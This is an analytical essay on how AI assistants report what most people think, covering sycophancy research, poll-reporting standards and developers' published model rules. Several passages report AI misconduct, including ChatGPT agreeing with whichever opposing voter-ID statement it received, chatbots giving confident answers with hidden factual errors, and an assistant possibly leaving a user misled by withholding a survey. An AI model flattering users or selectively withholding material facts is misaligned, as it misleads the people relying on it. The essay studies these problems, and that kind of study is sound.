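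Suppose a user thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a view is common, which gives odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The assistant then tells her that the view is common. If she believes the assistant says this 90 per cent of the time when a view is common and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, her odds are multiplied by 90/60, or 1.5. Her new odds are 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. If she believes the assistant says this only 10 per cent of the time when a view is not common, her odds are multiplied by 9, and she ends up 86 per cent sure.

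| What the user concludes, starting from 40% | The reply calls her view common | The reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that the assistant often reassures people | 50% | 14% |
| She takes the assistant at its word | 86% | 7% |

A user who expects reassurance but gets a vague reply may conclude that her view is rarer than she thought, even if the assistant was vague only because it had no information about her team.

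Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar model to explain their results, in which users who are used to some sycophancy allow for it and keep the useful information, and are misled only when the amount is unexpected. In support of this, participants who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

Other studies suggest that people are poor at noticing sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants talked to either a standard chatbot or a personalised one. Their average sycophancy ratings were 4.6 and 4.4, close to the neutral midpoint of a scale where 9 meant strongly sycophantic. People who can't tell a flattering answer from a frank one could still discount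 everything an assistant tells them by a fixed amount, which would protect them on average but not in a particular conversation.

Users may also discount an answer because they distrust its source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economic policy discussed it with ChatGPT. According to the published version, the researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among academic economists. A warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. ChatGPT was arguing for what most experts believe, but an accurate report that most people disagree with a user's party could easily prompt the same suspicion.

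In the Pew survey, 45 per cent of the adults who did not use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. The people who see an assistant's figures therefore probably trust assistants more than average.

A user who believes a figure still has to work out which people it applies to. The men in Riyadh extended a figure about the people in one room to their whole neighbourhood, but nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant's users would do something similar.

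### Talking to people afterwards

In a few experiments, people have talked to a chatbot and then to another person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students in Singapore discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student first talked to a chatbot that was based on the old GPT-3.5 model and either always agreed with them, always disagreed, or gave an argument for each side. The student then discussed the question by text with a person who followed a script, disagreeing with them and gradually moving towards a compromise.

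| Share of the student's remarks to the person | Chatbot had agreed | Chatbot had given both sides | Chatbot had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed agreement | 49% | 39% | 31% |
| Expressed disagreement | 12% | 11% | 14% |

After a chatbot agreed with them, students were more agreeable towards someone who opposed their view. If the chatbot's agreement had made them feel that most people shared their view, they should have defended it more firmly. Song and colleagues think the students picked up the chatbot's manner.

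The result is fragile, though. The researchers treated 502 exchanges as independent, although each student contributed about six, and only the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots was statistically clear. The discussion also could not end until both sides agreed, which rewards conciliation. The researchers did not measure what students thought other people believed.

A larger experiment placed the AI among a person's peers. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people to rate how strongly they believed true and false political statements. Some participants then saw the ratings and reasons of three other people. The rest saw those of two people and a bot, which had the right answer and adapted its argument to the participant's preferred news sources and style. On a five-point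 scale, participants who saw the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only people.

Participants next chose whom to follow, and 70 per cent of those who could follow the bot did so at least once. They also seemed to follow more accurate people. This could matter for pluralistic ignorance, because people judge what others think largely from those they follow. But the measure exaggerates the difference. To compare only human contacts, Proma and colleagues excluded the bot if a participant had followed it and the most accurate person if not. Excluding the best of three people makes a participant's contacts look less accurate than they were. The statements also concerned matters of fact, so the experiment shows that people will learn from a bot in their network but doesn't show that they will believe it about one another's opinions.

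A group of AI agents can create the impression of a majority on its own. Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, had 29 people discuss giving to a children's charity with five AI agents who favoured donating. Participants whose agents resembled them in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation rated the group's norms in favour of donating more highly and felt more pressure to conform than participants whose agents were unlike them. Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, compared with a rise from $0.16 to $0.38 in the other group. One participant said that if others, in this case the AI agents, were donating, "I should do the same".

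The size of these effects is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but broader claims about groups of agents are consistent with their direction. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that talking to several agents changed people's opinions more than talking to one and made them feel more pressure to side with the majority. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants working on informative tasks changed their opinions fastest when the agents presented a majority.

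The norms in these experiments were the agents', not those of any human population. Five agents built on the same model are also closer to one opinion repeated five times than to five people who happen to agree. A user who treats the agents as a sample of colleagues or neighbours makes the same mistake as the churchgoers who took Mrs. Salt's view for the whole town's.

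## What an honest report of an opinion distribution contains

A majority statement can be true and still leave a user with the wrong idea of what others think. Suppose Rosa believes that most undocumented immigrants in the United States should be able to stay legally. She is wondering whether to say so at work, and asks an assistant whether most Americans agree with her. It searches the web and replies:

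> No, most Americans with an opinion oppose legal status for people who entered the country illegally.

This accurately describes the answers to one poll question. Morris, who writes the newsletter *Strength In Numbers*, asked 1,035 American adults in 2026 about an "amnesty program" for people who had entered the country illegally. Forty-seven per cent opposed it and 45 per cent supported it. Leaving out the other 8 per cent turns the opponents into a 51 per cent majority (47 out of 92).

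But in a poll published in February, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked voters to choose between two policies for most undocumented immigrants. Fifty-nine per cent preferred a pathway to legal status and 34 per cent preferred deportation. By the same arithmetic, 63 per cent of voters with an opinion agree with Rosa.

Pollsters already have rules for reporting a poll fairly. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the country's main body for survey researchers, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. Researchers who follow it publish the exact questions with their results. They also report who paid for the research, which population they studied, how and when they found respondents, how many people answered, how they weighted the answers, and the limitations.

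All this can fill several pages, which is far too long for a chat reply. An assistant has to include the details whose omission would mislead this particular user, and link to the rest.

### The full split

The worst word in the 16-word reply to Rosa is "no", because the poll found an almost even division. Giving every answer, including the undecided, removes the error and adds six words:

> Americans are split: 45% support legal status for people who entered the country illegally, 47% oppose it and 8% took neither side.

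"Split" is more accurate than "slightly more oppose it" because of sampling error, which arises because a pollster reaches only some of the population. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving each answer and n is the number of respondents, the 95 per cent margin of error on the lead in a simple random sample is

1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n].

The margin of error on the opponents' two-point lead in Morris's question is 5.8 percentage points, so they could be ahead by almost eight points or behind by almost four. People often wrongly apply the margin for either share alone, about 3 points, to the lead.

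Narrow majorities need the same care. AP-NORC's *About 6 in 10 think Trump has gone too far* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of adults thought the president had gone too far in deporting immigrants living in the country illegally. In a random sample of 1,000 people, 52 per cent would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from 49 to 55 per cent, so "about half" is safer than "most".

An assistant can't attach a margin like this to every poll. AAPOR requires one for probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random from a known list. When people volunteer, as in many online panels, researchers must either explain the model behind any margin they give or say they are not giving one.

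Reporting the full split also stops a writer from choosing whichever true summary suits the argument. PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers gave military recruits two accurate but opposite summaries of the same survey of their peers. In one, the researchers called authoritarianism somewhat popular because only a minority strongly disagreed with it. In the other, they called it somewhat unpopular because more recruits disagreed than agreed. Both would be true if, for example, 20 per cent strongly disagreed, 25 per cent disagreed, 20 per cent were neutral and 35 per cent agreed. Neither summary would mislead a reader who saw all four numbers.

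### Who answered, when, and what they were asked

The second version of the reply still says "Americans", although Morris polled adults, some of whom can't vote, and Quinnipiac polled only voters. The Program for Public Consultation's *Bipartisan Majorities in the Battlegrounds Agree on Proposals* (2026) reports that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans would offer legal residence to long-settled immigrants without a criminal record who pay a penalty and any taxes they owe. Its surveys covered 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts, so an assistant should not present the results as the view of the whole country.

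Opinion on this question has also changed quickly. Quinnipiac has asked it repeatedly, and the table combines its February result with results from Quinnipiac University (2025) and a report by the news site Mahoning Matters.

| Poll | Prefer a pathway to legal status | Prefer deportation | Lead for the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| June 2025 | 64% | 31% | 33 points |
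| December 2025 | 57% | 35% | 22 points |
| February 2026 | 59% | 34% | 25 points |

With samples of about 1,000, the share of people giving an answer can shift by about four points between polls by chance alone. So the rise to June 2025 and the fall after it were probably real, but the last change may have been chance. An assistant that relied on the June figure from its training data would have overstated the lead by eight points in February.

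Question wording matters most here. Morris also asked the same adults about a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. Seventy-six per cent were in favour and 18 per cent against, a lead of 58 points, whereas support for "amnesty" trailed opposition by two points. Morris attributes this 60-point swing entirely to wording.

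The two questions describe different policies, so that explanation is too simple. Someone can consistently oppose legal status for everyone who entered illegally and support it for settled taxpayers with clean records. The word "amnesty" may well have put people off too, but measuring its effect would require two questions that differ only in that word.

An honest report also has to say what each poll question proposed and for whom, because majorities that seem to contradict each other can be compatible. In a Harvard/Harris poll quoted in *Latest Harvard/Harris Poll Demonstrates Why Immigration Enforcement Is Hard*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, 73 per cent supported deporting immigrants who were in the country illegally and had committed crimes. That is compatible with Quinnipiac's majority for letting most undocumented immigrants stay, since the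 73 per cent figure concerns only those who had committed crimes.

Naming the pollster, population, year and proposal adds eight words to the reply:

> In a 2026 Strength In Numbers poll of US adults, 45% supported an "amnesty program" for people who entered the country illegally, 47% opposed it and 8% took neither side.

Rosa can now see that the question is not quite the one she asked. She wanted to know about undocumented immigrants in general, many of whom entered legally and overstayed a visa. The Quinnipiac question is closer to hers, and adding it takes the reply from 30 words to 52:

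> Support for legalizing undocumented immigrants depends on the question asked. In a February 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 59% of US voters preferred a pathway to legal status for most undocumented immigrants and 34% preferred deporting them. In a 2026 Strength In Numbers poll, US adults split 45% to 47% on an "amnesty program" for people who entered illegally.

This version makes the evidence look more evenly balanced than it is, although every statement in it is correct. Stanford University's *Pathways to Citizenship*, a review of American polls, finds that more people support a pathway to citizenship than oppose it in nearly every form of the question. Support ranges from 53 to 68 per cent on general questions, and from 55 to 70 per cent on questions that offer a pathway as the alternative to deportation.

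Stanford University's *Deportation Policies* finds that Americans also support the general idea of deporting undocumented immigrants. People can say yes to both ideas when pollsters ask about them separately. A question that makes them choose, as Quinnipiac's does, gives a better answer to someone who wants to know which side is larger. The "amnesty" result is the unusual one, and the reply should begin with the usual one:

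> Yes, most polls show this. In a February 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 59% of US voters preferred a pathway to legal status for most undocumented immigrants and 34% preferred deporting them. But when another 2026 poll asked adults about "amnesty" for people who entered illegally, they split 45% to 47%.

This is four words shorter than the previous version and more informative. It leaves out the second pollster's name and the figure for undecided respondents, but a link could supply both.

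### What the percentages leave out

A percentage counts someone who slightly dislikes a policy the same as someone who would march against it. In the team of ten, the seven who oppose the evening rule might find it a mild nuisance, while the three who support it might depend on it to get home early. A member deciding whether to complain would want to know that most colleagues agree with her and that the others might be angry. AAPOR's code requires pollsters to disclose the exact answer options, which show whether a poll measured strength of feeling, though the code does not list this as a separate item.

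A report should also make clear whether a figure measures private or expressed opinion. Polls are meant to measure private opinion, though social desirability bias can affect the answers. The team's message channel contains only expressed opinion, so an assistant summarising it can truthfully say that most of the messages support the evening rule, but not that most of the team does.

People who don't answer can cause a much larger error than sampling does. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 staff complete a survey, and 28 of them, or 70 per cent, oppose a rule. If the other 60 all support the rule, the true figure is 28 per cent, and if they all oppose it, the true figure is 88 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to fill in a survey. "Twenty-eight of the 40 people who answered" is honest and almost as short as "70 per cent of staff".

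In very small groups, a full report can reveal individual members' opinions. If a survey finds that all ten members of a team dislike a rule, anyone who hears the result knows what each of them thinks. AAPOR tells researchers not to release anything that could identify participants, and to consider what someone could work out using readily available AI tools. An assistant with access to a survey of a small team may therefore have to say "a clear majority" instead of giving the count.

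For Rosa, two more sentences cover these limits and bring the reply to 66 words:

> Yes, most polls show this. In a February 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 59% of US voters preferred a pathway to legal status for most undocumented immigrants and 34% preferred deporting them. But when another 2026 poll asked adults about "amnesty" for people who entered illegally, they split 45% to 47%. These are answers given to pollsters, and they don't show how strongly people feel or what your colleagues think.

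The final version is about four times as long as the misleading one. If there is room for only one sentence, the one about Quinnipiac is the best to keep, because it gives the pollster, date, population, both options and the share choosing each in 25 words. The sentence about colleagues is the next most useful, because without it Rosa might assume that her office resembles the country.

### Measured and generated opinion

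Some figures that look like poll results come from a language model. Under the amended AAPOR code, AI-generated responses are not research participants, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created with AI. Researchers who mix generated and human answers must make this clear, explain how they produced the generated ones, and report how many humans answered. When AAPOR (2026) proposed the changes, it also said it would replace the code's fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews because AI's role in survey research is changing so quickly.

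In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report that AAPOR commissioned, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) explain that a generated response approximates what a person might say, whereas a survey response records what a person did say. They note that researchers have not agreed on when, if ever, generated answers can replace human ones, and they consider full replacement especially risky.

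The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne also excludes AI-generated data from its averages (*Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, 2026). Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

These rules are for researchers, but an assistant can create the same confusion if it finds generated or invented data while searching and repeats it as a poll. In August 2026 AAPOR (2026) condemned an organisation that had admitted making up polls as a "social experiment". At least one news outlet, several aggregators and a political candidate had already shared the polls. A professional layout doesn't show that a poll is real, so an assistant should look for the number of human respondents and the name of whoever interviewed them.

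An assistant may also estimate a percentage itself. If Rosa asks what her colleagues think, the assistant has no survey to consult, but "about 60 per cent of them probably agree with you" would sound like a measurement. Adding "I have no survey of your colleagues, so this is a guess" would help her judge how much weight to give the number. Since models' direct estimates are often wrong by ten points or more, a wide range would be more honest than a single figure.

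### Numbers, words and pictures

The form of a report can matter as much as its content. Researchers ran three experiments to test whether learning what their peers believed would make people less likely to accept doubtful claims that fitted their worldview. They compared this with explaining why the claim was wrong, and presented the information about peers differently in each experiment.

| How people learned what their peers believed | Result |
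|---|---|
| A single figure | Affected belief, but less than a refutation did |
| A distribution of four values, described in words | Had little effect |
| A graph of 25 values | Reduced belief as much as a refutation did, and the two together worked best |

The graph may have worked because people could see where most of their peers stood, whereas the verbal version left them to work that out. But the graph also contained more values, and because each experiment tested a different format, other differences between the experiments could explain part of the result. The researchers measured belief in the claims, not what people thought about others. Still, the results give some reason to prefer a small chart to a list of percentages in a sentence, and the husbands in Riyadh also saw a chart. A chart adds no words to a reply, though an assistant that answers by voice can't use one.

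Vague words can be more persuasive than numbers, which is one reason an honest report should avoid them. *Testing verbal quantifiers for social norms messages in cancer screening* compared messages that described screening attendance in words with messages that gave the number. Among people who had been disinclined to attend, the words increased willingness to go, but the number did not. True attendance was 43 per cent, so the words may have worked by letting readers imagine a higher figure. A health campaign might accept that, but a user who asks an assistant how many people share her view wants the actual figure.

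### Citing a majority without pressing the user to join it

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt a belief because many other people seem to hold it. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can find passages in news articles that are likely to trigger this and eight other biases. It defines a bandwagon trigger as a passage that encourages readers to agree with a claim by presenting it as something a large or growing majority believes. Citing a poll does not count unless the writer uses it "to create social pressure or imply that deviating from the majority is unreasonable".

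In one of their examples, parents are told that millions have already switched to a new baby formula and asked whether they are still using the old one. In the acceptable version, parents are told that 60 per cent of 1,000 parents surveyed preferred the new formula, and that the sample was not nationally representative. In Rosa's case, "59% of US voters preferred a pathway" reports the poll result, while "Most voters have moved on from deportation, so your colleagues would be out of touch to object" uses the same poll to apply pressure.

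The line between the two is hard to draw. One trained annotator marked bandwagon triggers in three of the 50 articles and the other in four, and the published figures imply that they agreed on only one article. The definition's warning signs include the phrase "most people" and polling figures that stress consensus without qualification. A statement that gives only the majority view is therefore closer to a trigger than one that also gives the date, the population and the full split. The definition describes news passages likely to bias a reader, and nobody has shown that it predicts how an assistant's users respond.

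A neutrally worded figure can still influence readers and do harm. In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, people who learned that a belief was more common than they had expected raised their rating of how likely it was to be true by about 5 points, compared with about half a point among those whose expectations were met. This can be reasonable on a question of fact, where other people's beliefs are some evidence. On a question of values, such as whether immigrants should be able to stay, a majority is much weaker evidence of who is right. Rosa asked what others think, and a reply that reports only that leaves her to form her own view.

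### The public and the experts

"Most people agree" and "most experts agree" are different claims, and a user may need either. On a factual question, expert opinion is better evidence of the truth, but public opinion is a better guide to how colleagues will react. In the eleven-country climate experiment, 71 to 88 per cent of the public accepted that humans are causing climate change, while almost all climate scientists do. An assistant that gave only the public figure might make the science seem less settled than it is. If it gave only the scientists' figure, a doubter might feel more isolated than she is.

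Experts can't settle Rosa's question in the same way. Economists can estimate how legal status would affect wages or tax revenue, but whether those effects justify the policy also depends on values. Fettach and De Bie treat expert endorsement much as they treat polls. It becomes a trigger when a writer uses someone's authority in place of evidence.

False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when they are not. In research published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts on a panel took each side of several issues. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side thought there was less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the numbers did. They also distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel largely agreed and issues on which it was divided.

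Those participants could see the full count, and the paired comments still distorted their impression. An assistant that reports a split of 90 to 10 and then gives each side's arguments a paragraph could have the same effect. The 52-word reply to Rosa made a similar mistake with polls by giving an unusual result the same prominence as a typical one. If a user wants the arguments as well as the numbers, the assistant can repeat how small the minority is when it presents that side's arguments.

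### How chatbots answered election questions

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, described in *Introducing NewsBench*. It gave the four chatbots 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs and graded about 12,500 answers for accuracy, political neutrality and quality of sources. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on at least one of these criteria, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error.

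The 90 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often a user would be told something false. At least 54 in every 100 election answers must have failed only for their political lean or their sources. Across all subjects, about a quarter of answers leaned to one side and 15 per cent cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, so these two faults together could affect at most about 40 in 100 answers. The election answers must therefore have had these faults considerably more often, or have failed for other faults in their sources.

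Forum AI used its own AI judges, which matched the consensus of its human experts 86 per cent of the time. Combining three tests magnifies the judges' mistakes. If each test wrongly failed 14 per cent of faultless answers, and these mistakes were independent, about 36 per cent of faultless answers would fail at least one test. This calculation is only an illustration, because Forum AI does not report that its judges err this way. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to review the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

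Across all subjects, 9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 25 per cent of Gemini's, 41 per cent of Claude's and 43 per cent of Grok's. Yet Claude had the best average score for source quality, so citing a good source does not guarantee that an assistant has copied the right figure from it. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

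In one of the audit's examples, Claude and Grok were asked about liberals' views on gun regulation and cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer, while better answers relied on sources such as Pew and Gallup. A user who saw only the percentage would have had no reason to doubt it, so an answer should include the pollster's name, which takes only two or three words.

In another example, the researchers gave the chatbots two opposing statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received. An assistant that does this could give users with opposing views different accounts of what most people believe.

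A different test produced much better results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news in February 2026, and many answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer in which every detail has to be right, which may explain much of the difference from the Forum AI audit. But the chatbots did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. Someone in Rosa's position might ask why most Americans oppose legal status for undocumented immigrants, and an honest reply would have to correct that premise before answering.

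## When an assistant should say what most people think

Rosa asked what most Americans think, so an assistant that has found the polls has little reason to withhold them. But many people who misjudge what others think never ask. Suppose Ana's company of 100 also expects staff to answer messages in the evening, and an anonymous survey of all 100 found 70 against the rule and 30 for it. Ana asks an assistant to help word a reply to a late message and mentions that she seems to be the only person who minds. The assistant can just write the reply, or it can also tell her the survey result.

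The case for volunteering it has four premises.

1. The user is keeping quiet because of a mistaken belief about what others think.
2. The assistant has good evidence that the belief is mistaken.
3. The user would want to know.
4. An assistant that leaves the belief alone leaves the user misled.

An assistant can seldom tell why someone is silent. Feeling outnumbered has only a small average effect on whether people speak up, and Ana may simply dislike arguments. But some users give the reason themselves. If Ana writes that she hasn't complained only because everyone else is fine with the rule, the assistant can notice that her claim about everyone else is wrong without guessing at her motives.

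The second premise fails most often. Nobody has surveyed most workplaces, and models' estimates of opinion are often wrong by ten points or more. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wanted its models to behave, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one. By that standard, an assistant without a survey should usually tell Ana that it doesn't know what her colleagues think. That still helps a little, because it doesn't confirm her guess.

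The third premise is easier to accept, since people who want help with a decision usually want the facts that could change it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out, because the user presumably wants the whole program to work. Ana's belief about her colleagues could undermine her plans, just as another bug could stop the program from working.

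Whether the assistant's silence misleads Ana depends on the rest of its reply. Leaving out what most people think does not by itself deceive her. But if the assistant advises her to be cautious because she is on her own, it repeats her mistake and bases its advice on it. OpenAI's 2025 rules went further and classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth as "lying by omission". If the assistant has the survey in front of it, its silence comes close to that description.

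### Whether a majority is evidence

One objection is that a view's popularity often has no bearing on whether it is right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when it does. Suppose 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each person's chance is 45 per cent. If the other 100 copy the first person, the majority is only as reliable as that one person.

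The calculation can't be done for a question such as whether the evening rule is fair, because nobody can say how often people judge such questions correctly. The philosopher Alison Hills adds that someone who accepts moral advice on trust, even reliable advice, may not understand why it is right.

The best reply is that Ana is deciding what to do about the rule at work, not asking whether it is fair, since she already has a view on that. Her colleagues' opinions are very good evidence of how they would react to a complaint, even if they are poor evidence of whether it is justified.

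The objection is stronger when a user is still making up their mind. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the assistant adds, unprompted, that most people eat it. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. The user will therefore probably take this fact as a reason to think eating meat is acceptable, though the assistant never said so. The assistant has good reason to leave the fact out unless the user asks what others think or is deciding how to act among them.

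### Whether the figure puts pressure on the user

People also tend to move towards the majority view whether or not it is evidence of anything, as the men at Princeton did. The objection is that an assistant that volunteers a majority view interferes with the user's independence, even if it words that view neutrally.

But Ana already feels pressure from a majority that doesn't exist, and keeping quiet about the survey would leave that pressure in place. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it told its models that refusing to discuss a controversial subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

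The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for instance by making someone believe something false or fear something harmless. Giving Ana the survey result does the opposite, because it replaces a false belief with a true one that matters to her decision. Using the same result to make one of the rule's 30 supporters feel foolish could still be manipulative.

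This reply covers only users who already misjudge what the majority thinks. Someone who has never wondered what colleagues think is under no such pressure until the assistant mentions them. A correction also relieves pressure on a user who wrongly thought she was alone in her view, but increases it on one who wrongly thought others shared his. Noggle's account would permit both corrections, since both replace error with truth, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should offer the second to someone who hasn't asked.

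### One company and a very large audience

A friend who misjudges public opinion misleads a few people, and other people's friends make different mistakes. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's billion weekly users read one statement about what most people think each week, that would be ten million statements a week. Random errors in them would largely cancel out across the population, but a shared bias would shift readers' beliefs about public opinion in the same direction.

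An assistant could cause such a shift without stating anything false. Suppose most of the public sides with the left on five contested issues and with the right on five others. If the assistant volunteers majority opinion only on the first five, its users will conclude that the public is further to the left than it is, and nobody could detect the pattern from a single conversation.

Companies can't avoid the problem by telling their assistants never to mention majorities, because an assistant that calls a view "common" or "controversial" still hints at how many people hold it. A figure from a named pollster is much easier to check than a hint. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to avoid guesses and selective disclosure than to avoid quoting good polls.

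Letting an assistant decide when to say what most people think raises the question of who holds its company to account. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion without the accountability that justifies it. A doctor can lose a licence or be sued, but there is no licence to take from Claude and no liability for its mistakes. Anthropic may also have an interest in what Claude answers. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes a concern that Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic could conflict with its commitment to building trust in information, for example when researchers examine Anthropic critically or users compare Claude with its competitors. A similar conflict could arise when a user asks how many people want stricter regulation of AI companies.

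OpenAI has partly answered this worry. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company opposes AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". In August 2025, it also compared a crowd's views on how models should behave with the rankings of a model told to apply the Model Spec, and found that they broadly agreed. As the company acknowledged, the Spec leaves room for interpretation, so the result depends on which model does the ranking. Broad agreement about model behaviour is also weak justification for an assistant to volunteer majority opinion, because the people most likely to lose when it does so are in the minority.

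A fixed rule would protect against selective disclosure better than case-by-case discretion. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to rules, but they accept that rules are more predictable, make breaches easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. These advantages matter here because selective disclosure shows up only across many conversations. An assistant could, for example, correct any mistaken claim about opinion that affects what the user is about to do, whichever side the correction favours. Outside researchers could then use matched pairs of users to test whether it follows the rule.

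### What developers have published

OpenAI's 2025 rules on neutrality, honesty and sycophancy do not specifically address when an assistant should report the share of people who hold a view, or which population it should describe, but several of the rules still affect statements about what most people think.

| OpenAI's 2025 rule | How it applies to other people's opinions |
|---|---|
| On moral questions, give context such as laws and social norms, usually without taking a stance | The assistant may mention what most people accept, even to a user who is still deciding |
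| Give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support" | The assistant has to judge how widely people accept each view |
| Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question | Users with opposing views should get the same national figure |
| Gently correct factual errors, then respect the user's decision | The assistant can correct Ana once but shouldn't press her to complain |
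| Use round numbers or ranges when uncertain | "About half" is better than an invented 52 per cent |

The rule on attention could entrench pluralistic ignorance. OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts or how a model should measure it. If a model judges acceptance by how often a view appears in public text, people who keep quiet will count for less, and a slim majority could get less attention than the minority. The rule also combines popularity with evidence, which can conflict, although the company told its models to emphasise scientific support on factual questions.

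Anthropic takes a different approach to political subjects, training Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth" (Fortune, 2025). Under either approach, users may judge how many people hold each view by the length of the arguments for it, so the assistant should also state the measured share of people who hold each view.

Even-handedness also doesn't show that a model reports opinion accurately. A model could present both sides fairly while misstating how many people are on each. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that in Anthropic's own test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 per cent, and two Claude models scored 95 and 94. All three models date from 2025. The Decoder also sees the training as a way to align Claude with current political demands in the United States. If that is right, it shows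 how political pressure on one company can affect a very large number of conversations.

OpenAI has since made two relevant changes to its rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Ana's remark that nobody else minds is such a premise. In October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced OpenAI's reorganisation of the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty covers being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values favour telling Ana about the survey.

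The October version also tells models to follow relevant social norms. As with the norm-compliant robots, this could work against Ana. A model that infers the norms from public behaviour might help her comply with a rule that most of her colleagues want to abolish.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on users' independence, according to which a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases.

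Assistants also do not always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of its Model Spec (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 older models against their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation.

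### Four users

The difficult cases arise because users differ in what they believe and where they work. Two of Ana's colleagues, Carl and Dina, also misjudge what people at the company think, but in different ways. Rosa works somewhere else, and the assistant has no survey of her office.

| User | Own view | What the user believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Against the evening rule | Nobody else minds it | 70 of 100 staff oppose it |
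| Carl | For the rule | About 66 staff support it | 30 support it |
| Dina | Against the rule | Everyone opposes it | 70 oppose it |
| Rosa | For legal status for most undocumented immigrants | Unsure whether others agree | 59% of US voters agree, but only 20% of her office |

Ana's case is the easiest. She has stated her mistaken belief, the assistant has a survey of the people it concerns, and the correction would reduce the pressure on her. The assistant should tell her that 70 of the 100 staff oppose the rule. It shouldn't add that they will back her if she complains, because a count of private opinions doesn't show who will speak up. If the whole staff has seen the result, the assistant should tell her that too.

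Ana's employer may limit what an assistant can tell her, though. Companies can build their own assistants on OpenAI's models, and under the 2025 rules they could mark information as confidential. The model then had to protect that information, if necessary by answering as if it didn't know. So if management had marked the survey confidential, a workplace assistant could have followed OpenAI's rules and still left Ana thinking she was alone in her view.

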